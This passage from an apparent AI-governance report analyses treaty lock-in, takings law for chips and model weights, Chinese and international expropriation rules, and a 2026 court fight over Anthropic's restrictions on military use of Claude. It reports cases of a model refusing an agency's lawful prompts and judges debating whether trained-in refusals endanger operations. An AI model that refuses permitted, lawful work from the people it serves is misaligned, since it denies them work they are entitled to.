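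*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that the usual political penalties would still be needed alongside its agents. The proposal therefore supplements self-enforcing limits with a technical obstacle to violations.

### A limit that nobody can change

A limit strong enough to hold against any government might also preserve a mistake. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors read old rules differently. A digital system can store many copies of its goals and use them to correct errors, and AI systems can replace officials who might change their minds. To last that long, an institution would also have to withstand outside attack.

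A treaty between a few states is far from that scenario, but a fixed technical limit can go wrong much sooner. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations because they produce dangerous models. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, after two years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with about 10²⁵ operations. The chips would still enforce the limit, but it would no longer stop developers from training such models. A rule could also be too strict and block work the parties had not foreseen, such as defensive research.

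*Treaty-Following AI* leaves room for correction, since its treaties could have a fixed duration, procedures for amendment and withdrawal, and rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. The binding commitments in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also last for a set period. But *Treaty-Following AI* presents "nearly irrevocable" commitments as an attraction, and each way out makes a commitment less reassuring. A rule does not bind a government that can change it alone, but if every party must agree to a change, one that benefits from a mistake in the rule can block its correction.

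The parties could require four out of five to sign an amendment, and split the signing key so that four shares are needed. Hobbes would call those four the real sovereign. Hart would reply that they have authority only when they follow the agreed procedure, though here the chips, rather than officials, would check the signatures. An expiry date is simpler. If a limit lapses after five years unless everyone renews it, a mistake lasts at most five years, but a holder that wants to escape the limit only has to wait.

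## What constitutional and international law say about a state taking compute or weights

Most technical limits on chips and models are still proposals, but nearly every state already has written rules on when it may take private property. In the United States, the main rule is the Takings Clause at the end of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The government may therefore take almost anything if it has a public purpose and pays the owner. Compensation is based on what the owner loses, even if the government gains far more. When an owner has to sue for the money, the Treasury usually pays from a permanent fund for court judgments, so the agency that took the property may pay nothing from its own budget.

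### Why a president needs a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them. The companies kept legal title, but their presidents now ran the mills under government instructions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Congress had not given him power to seize the mills, and had rejected such a power five years earlier. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the strike went ahead.

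Judges now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. On this reasoning, a president who sent officers into a data centre without statutory authority would probably lose in court. But *Youngstown* protects owners only against a president who acts without Congress. If Congress had passed a law authorising the seizure of steel mills, the companies could have claimed compensation but probably could not have kept control of the mills.

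A court can order officials to return property they had no authority to take, but if a statute authorised the taking, the owner can normally get only money. A company that wanted its weights back would therefore challenge the government's authority, while one that wanted payment would generally have to accept that authority.

### Chips, buildings and rules on their use

The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for movable goods it physically takes, just as it must for land. The Supreme Court held this in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), after the Horne family refused to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government under a federal scheme to support prices. The required share came to 47% in one season. Justia's *Just Compensation* explains that the government owed the raisins' market value, without subtracting what growers gained from the scheme. It could not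 avoid payment by promising growers a share of any profit from selling the raisins. Chips are also movable goods, so if the army seized 100,000 of them and their market price were $30,000 each, the government would owe $3 billion.

The public use requirement is a weak obstacle. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a Connecticut city took Susette Kelo's house so that private developers could rebuild the area and bring in jobs and taxes. Five of the nine justices accepted this as a public use. On the same reasoning, Congress could probably authorise the government to take one company's data centre, with compensation, and hand it to a competitor with a defence contract. Many American states have since restricted such takings, but their laws do not bind the federal government.

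Owners do worse in court when the government only restricts how they use their property. New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court weighed the owner's financial loss, its investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit and use some of its building rights on nearby sites. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reports the common observation that owners tend to win when courts apply a fixed rule, as in *Horne*, and that the government does much better under *Penn Central*.

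A court would almost certainly judge a training compute threshold under *Penn Central*. The owner of a large data centre could still use it to serve customers or train smaller models, so the court would probably award no compensation. Even a rule that made chips worthless might not require compensation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that owners of movable goods should know that new regulation might make those goods commercially worthless. The United States could therefore probably join a treaty that capped training runs and not have to compensate its AI companies.

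A government can owe less compensation for destroying property than for using it. In December 1941, American army engineers blew up oil depots in Manila as Japanese forces approached. The government paid for the oil and transport equipment it had taken or destroyed, but not for the depots, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for them. If foreign troops were about to capture a data centre, the government could likewise wipe the weights without owing compensation. The closest peacetime precedent is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees. By analogy, a government that deletes a dangerous model is likely to owe much less than one that keeps the model for its own use.

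### When the government copies a model

If officials copy a company's weights to a government machine and leave the original in place, the company can still run the model and sell access to it. The company has lost no physical object, but whether it has lost property depends on which legal right it relies on.

Copyright would give the holder of the weights only modest help. Copyhype, a site about copyright law, points out that a government which takes a digital copy of a copyrighted work acquires none of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Running the model would probably involve making more copies, which only the owner may do. But federal law lets copyright owners claim money from the government, not stop it, and weights may have no copyright because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. A patent on some part of the model would be no safer. According to Dolbow, the federal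 appeals court that hears patent cases has consistently rejected claims that the government took a patent, and neither that court nor the Supreme Court has squarely decided whether patents are property under the Takings Clause.

Trade secrets are the best fit for model weights. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency secret research data so it could sell pesticides, and the agency planned to publish some of the data and use it when judging competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that its value lies in keeping others out. Monsanto was entitled to compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality. It had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because the law by then specified what the agency would do with the data and Monsanto submitted it anyway.

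Compensation is based on the owner's loss, so the amount depends on what officials do with the copied weights. The table uses a hypothetical model that would earn its owner $6 billion before competitors caught up, including $0.3 billion from government customers.

| What the government does with the copy | Loss to the company |
|---|---|
| Stores it and never runs it | Close to nothing |
| Runs it instead of paying for access | $0.3 billion |
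| Also gives it to a competitor that wins half the company's other business | $3.15 billion |
| Publishes it, so that nobody pays for access | $6 billion |

A court might award nothing even when the government runs the model, because the secret is still kept from everyone else, whereas *Monsanto* concerned publication and use for the benefit of competitors. The company would reply that it has lost the right to keep the government out, citing *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when California let union organisers enter farms. The company probably has the better argument, since officials would be using for free a model that other customers pay to use. But it would win only about $0.3 billion, which won't deter an agency that values private use of the model at $4 billion.

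The company also has to discover the copying. It has six years to bring a claim, and a court may extend the period if the government concealed what it did. But a company that only suspects copying will have trouble proving it, and the government can ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. The Takings Clause is therefore a weak obstacle to secret copying, since detection is unlikely and the loss is small. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, may be a greater obstacle because it can require officials to get a warrant before accessing the company's computers.

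Congress could also avoid most of these claims by making a copy of the weights a condition of a licence. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished the raisin growers from Monsanto, a pesticide maker, on the ground that permission to sell a dangerous product is a benefit the government can attach conditions to. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," wrote Chief Justice John Roberts. A company that has spent years warning that its models are dangerous would find it awkward to argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to them. It could still object that inspectors only need to test a model, not keep a permanent copy.

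### Taking shares

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each large AI company's equity and leave its chips and weights with the company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that calling this a "one-time 50 percent tax" doesn't make it any less a taking, because control is central to ownership and Sanders openly wants the government to have control. If the label were enough, the blog argues, the government could take over anyone's house and call it a tax paid in kind.

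The argument is strong, but courts have not settled it. They normally treat taxes as outside the Takings Clause, but a tax that companies must pay in voting shares would be new. If a court found a taking, the government would owe the shares' market value, and the public fund would start with debts as large as its assets.

Companies can also agree to hand over shares, as Intel did in 2025 in exchange for federal money. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) objects to deals that require a company to give up part of itself for a government decision, and counts the government's special share in U.S. Steel as one of them. The Supreme Court has limited such bargains when a landowner needs a building permit. The government's demand must be related to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. The Court has not extended that test to company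 shares. A company that signs is also unlikely to sue a government whose approval it will need again.

### The statutes a president could use

Commentators mention the Defense Production Act of 1950 more often than any other law. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. A cloud company might have to give the armed forces time on its chips before serving anyone else. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials, but he can control their general distribution in the civilian market only if he finds that they are critical to national defence and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchases to expand production.

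Nothing in these titles clearly allows the government to take a company's weights. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let it expire in 1953. The priority rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a company that sells only access over the internet could say that it does not supply weights. The company could make the same argument if officials demanded a version of the model without its trained-in refusals, and the government would answer that it was ordering the existing product on different terms. The statute's definition of materials covers products and related technical information, which gives the government's case some support.

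Congress has extended most of the Act only for short periods, and those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, whose text GovInfo publishes, moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records the president's signature on 2 September. General government funding expires on the same date as the provisions, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that lawmakers had not yet agreed on spending totals for the rest of the year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a few provisions have no expiry date, including foreign investment review and protection from lawsuits for companies that break other contracts to obey a government order.

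A bill to extend the Act to 2031, H.R. 7688, passed its House committee 41 to 0 in April. It would let a president use the priority power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency himself, so the condition would barely slow him down, though it would make him give a public reason.

An older power to seize factories survives in section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act. The president can order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them, but must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote the section with manufacturers in mind. A court would have to decide whether a data centre is a plant or other facility that can produce the goods, and whether weights are goods. The government would have a better case against a chipmaker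 than against an AI developer.

Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Blocking freezes the property without transferring ownership. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners whom the president finds responsible. The president could use the Act to cut off a Chinese customer or freeze a foreign investor's stake, but it gives him no general power to confiscate an American company's weights.

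Export controls gave the government a simpler way to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. They require no emergency, and the government pays no compensation because it acquires nothing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company can challenge them mainly on constitutional grounds. But these controls only stop a company from sending technology to foreigners or letting them use it, and do not let the government run the model.

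Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to publish a patent application if publication would harm national security, and the inventor can claim compensation. These orders apply only to patent applications, so they do not cover training methods that a company never tries to patent.

### Licensing models and classifying research

Requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model would take a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would uphold such a requirement, or a system for classifying AI research as secret. It concentrates on free speech, the powers of agencies and due process, and does not address takings.

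Mark and Scher think licensing would probably survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech, including some software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, and won in two courts, though the appeal ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher argue that he won because people used his program to exchange ideas. Training algorithms are similar, since engineers write and discuss them. But the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads. Even if it did, courts allow some licensing of speech when the procedure has safeguards.

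They see more trouble in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Even with that authority, the ordinary rulemaking procedure may be too slow for AI. The statute should also define when a developer acquires a right to its licence, because the government must follow fair procedure before withdrawing that right.

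Classifying research is much harder to defend. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear research secret as soon as someone produces it, but courts have rarely tested this. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

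If Mark and Scher are right, the government can more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop researchers from explaining how to build one. This is a problem for any fixed cap on compute, because published improvements in training methods would make the cap less effective. A note published with the abstract (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*) describes the analysis as a starting point from outside the supervising team's field. The prediction about weights is less certain because no higher court has ruled on it and a company would argue that a model's weights cannot be separated from the text the model produces.

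### The rules in Chinese law

Article 13 of China's constitution, as amended in 2004, declares citizens' lawful private property inviolable but lets the state expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. Article 117 of the 2020 Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation, and Article 245 allows the authorities to requisition movable and immovable property in an emergency. They must return it after use and pay for any damage or loss. Article 51 of the National Defence Law also lets the state take equipment and facilities needed for mobilisation, with compensation for direct economic losses. On paper, a data centre owner in China has protections much like those of an owner in the United States.

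Copying weights falls under different provisions of Chinese law. Article 35 of the Data Security Law (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. These bodies need approval under strict procedures, but the article does not mention compensation. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) adds a general duty to assist intelligence work. Chinese law thus gives the government a much clearer route to a copy than American law does.

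The largest difference is who decides disputes. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, because Article 67 of the constitution gives the power to interpret the constitution to the legislature's Standing Committee. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, an owner can sue over a requisition or the amount of compensation, but Article 13 of that law excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The owner of a requisitioned office might win more compensation from a local government, but a company that refused an order from the security services would have little to argue in court.

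### What international law gives foreign owners

In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, by 87 votes to 2. Newly independent states wanted control of mines and oil fields that foreign companies owned. Under the resolution, a state may nationalise or requisition property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but must pay "appropriate compensation" in accordance with the state's own rules and international law. The phrase was a compromise between governments that wanted full and prompt payment and those that wanted to pay less. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the arbitrator in *Texaco v. Libya* (1977) treated this one as a statement of customary law.

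A state's sovereignty over its natural resources covers the land, water and fuel that a data centre uses, but does not obviously cover weights, which are man-made and may have come from another country. The conditions on expropriation are not limited to natural resources. After Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in 1922, the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Poland had also harmed a second company, which ran the factory and supplied patents and know-how. In 1928 the court held that a state which takes property unlawfully must restore it or pay its value, and must wipe out the consequences as far as possible. For copied weights, a tribunal would have to award money, because returning the file would not undo the copying.

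The international law of expropriation mostly protects foreigners. In *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), the US Supreme Court described it as concerned with the property of other states' nationals. If the United States took Anthropic's weights, Anthropic would have no claim under that law. Europe is an exception, since the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of everyone within a member state's jurisdiction, including that state's own companies.

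A treaty may protect foreign shareholders. The free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore allows expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and at fair market value, and it lets investors take the host government to arbitration. A Singaporean fund with 2% of an American AI company could claim for the fall in the value of its shares, though the company could not use the treaty. But the agreement also permits measures that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, so the government taking the property largely decides whether the exception applies.

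### Winning an award and collecting it

An investor who wins an award against a state must still collect the money. More than 150 states belong to the 1965 convention that set up the World Bank's arbitration centre. Article 54 requires each of them to enforce the centre's monetary awards as if they were final judgments of its own courts, but Article 55 preserves each country's law on immunity from seizure. Governments can usually protect embassies, military equipment and other property that serves public functions, but creditors can pursue commercial property such as a state company's cargo.

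In 2014, a tribunal in The Hague awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion against Russia, in a case under a different treaty. More than ten years later, the shareholders were still pursuing Russian assets through foreign courts. Seized compute would be an especially poor target for enforcement. A data centre run by the army is military property, and foreign bailiffs cannot reach any data centre inside the country that seized it.

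A large award can still hurt a government that wants to borrow or attract investment, but it matters less to a government that believes the model will decide a war.

### Rules against appropriation in space and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter than expropriation law because a state cannot make an appropriation lawful by paying for it. Article II states that outer space, including the Moon, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use it. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the rule when neither had landed a person on the Moon or could mine it. The treaty therefore required little of them, and Downs and his colleagues thought such treaties easy to keep.

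States disagreed about who could own space resources once mining looked possible. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, while disclaiming any national claim to the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles from 2020 that more than fifty states have signed, affirm that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. On this reading, a company may own the ice it digs up on the Moon even though no state may own the Moon itself. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have reserved resources in place for a future international regime, but fewer than twenty states are parties to it, and the main space powers never joined.

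The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) was meant to close this gap for the deep seabed. Article 136 makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Article 137 forbids states, companies and individuals from appropriating any part of them, and bars states from recognising such claims. Miners need a contract with the International Seabed Authority, to which all parties to the convention belong. A company that applies normally has to identify a site large enough for two mining operations of equal estimated value, and the Authority reserves half of the site for itself or for developing countries.

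Industrial countries objected to this regime. In 1994 states agreed to drop its production limits and its requirement to transfer technology, and most of those countries then joined. The United States never joined and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. A subsidiary of The Metals Company applied within days, and the Authority objected that nobody may mine there without its approval. The country best placed to exploit the resource had stayed outside the regime, and its domestic law offered companies a way to bypass the Authority.

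A treaty could declare that no state may appropriate frontier AI, but it would have to define what nobody may own. If the rule covered only "frontier AI" as a field, governments could accept that nobody owns the field and still claim every model they train, much as the Artemis states read Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. A rule that covered particular weights and chips would be clearer but much more expensive. Nobody owned the Moon or the deep seabed when states wrote those treaties, whereas companies already own most of the world's advanced chips and leading models. A government that joined would first have to take these assets from its own companies, and in the United States it would owe those companies compensation.

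## How courts and officials treated a company's limits on government use in 2026

In 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was already using Anthropic's Claude models under contract and wanted the company to drop two restrictions from its terms. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful. The dispute did not involve a taking, but it is a test of how far a constitution protects someone who tries to bind the state by contract.

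### The two refused uses and the February ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. By January 2026 the terms for the Department's use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he believed AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

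The Department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise the Department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Department. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

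The two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was too risky to use and the other that it was too important to do without. Lin later counted this against the government. But the threats made sense together as bargaining, because carrying out either one would have ended the supplier's say over how the military used the model.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted about an hour later that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered far more than military work. Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips Anthropic uses,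 both sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined under two statutes that Anthropic's products presented a supply-chain risk. His only supporting analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the social media posts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

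Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first, before Lin in California, challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The second, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the designation made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

### What Anthropic could and could not control

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. After approval, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, it has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests. The government did not dispute any of this and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

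Lin therefore called the terms for military work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Department did with Claude. It could sue over a breach but would have trouble learning of one, so p in the compliance condition would be close to zero unless someone inside the government disclosed the breach.

Restrictions trained into a model work differently, because the model can refuse a request on a classified network without the company's involvement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Trained-in refusals decided the case in Washington, while the California case centered on the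 contract.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the orders while the lawsuit continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the orders, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason the risk had grown. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news. At the hearing, the government's lawyer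 would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and hear objections before it takes away certain rights. Anthropic lost the right to compete for federal work and learned the facts behind its designation only through the lawsuit. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because the Department's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

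Lin also held that Hegseth had violated § 3252. Congress passed that statute in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. A company does not do that by openly insisting on its contract terms. The statute also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Department conceded procedural errors, and its files did not show which milder measures it had considered.

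The judge rejected one claim, that the president had violated the separation of powers. She also left the Department free to choose another supplier. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for setting limits on government use, but the court could not make the military accept those limits.

The Pentagon replied in a filing in the Washington case, which MLex (2026) reported on 3 September. It argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" with different statutory authorities, scopes and procedures, so Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) also pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that her judgment left the other designation standing.

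### The D.C. Circuit and "manipulation"

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions" and calling the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere risk.

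Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only subversive or deceptive ones. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. The National Law Review suggests that even a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could be designated, because it could "deny" the government access.

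| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract term |
| When Anthropic was entitled to respond | Before the designation | Afterwards was enough |
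| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests it wanted a broader law. But every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, the statute covers all of them, and the secretary decides which to exclude. The government had conceded in the case before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

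The ruling also creates a problem for proposals to train AI agents to obey the law. An agent trained to refuse only unlawful orders would be compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses", but it would sometimes mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one and refuse it. Under the majority's reasoning, its developer would have deliberately created that risk. The developer would face less legal risk if it put the restriction only in a contract, but a contract term could not block an unlawful order.

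The statutes' wording explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but the judges also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. It concluded that the contract dispute was the real cause. Lin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations, which she took to show that the Department would have made a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic in public. The rulings differed partly because she was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. Dislike of the terms may explain why a department stops using a product in its own systems, but not why it would tell contractors to end unrelated business with the supplier.

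### Where the appeals stood by December

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

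Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but not how often it declines requests to do so.

The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling.

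### The government's case

The government mainly argues that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses force but not Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If he understood them correctly, a commander might have had to wait for a company executive to respond.

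Judges also questioned the model's reliability. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the majority considered it reasonable to fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included the refusals at the public health agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. In Lin's milder account of the second incident, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

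Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a more careful version of the government's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in an essential role while reserving control over lawful military uses.

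This is a good reason for the Department to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker one for a boycott that reached into contractors' civilian business. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Allowing "all lawful uses" is adequate only if the law already sets adequate limits, which Amodei doubted about surveillance. A statute on both uses would address his concern and have the democratic authority that Anthropic's terms lack. It would also be harder to change than those terms, which a new chief executive could quickly drop.

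### Officials obeyed the president, then the judge

Hampton argued that a ruler depends on officials who could refuse. In February 2026, most officials carried out the president's order against Anthropic at once. The General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", citing the president's wishes. Other agencies followed within a week. There was no evidence that the Federal Reserve's board or the Social Security Administration took part, but Lin describes no agency that openly refused.

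Officials also appear to have obeyed Lin. The government appealed her injunction without seeking an emergency stay, an order that would have suspended it. The National Review opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly complying and letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude. Hart expected legal limits to work this way, with officials following a judge's orders because they accept them as law, even though she commands no police.

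The dispute was not a severe test of Hart's or Hampton's ideas. An official who switches from one chatbot to another does not obviously violate anyone's rights and can switch back later. Lin's injunction was also easy to comply with, because it did not require the Department to use Claude and parts of the government wanted Anthropic's products. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's new Mythos model in April. A court order to stop using a model in the middle of a war would show much more about whom officials obey.

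The dispute also bears on Weingast's problem of why one group should defend another. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, much as his model predicts for a competitor that stands to gain. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, technology trade associations, former heads of the armed services and 149 former judges. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and in Weingast's model a bystander resists because it expects to be next.

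However, none of these groups had to give up government business to support Anthropic, and filing a brief costs far less than losing a contract.

### Relief came late and covered part of the harm

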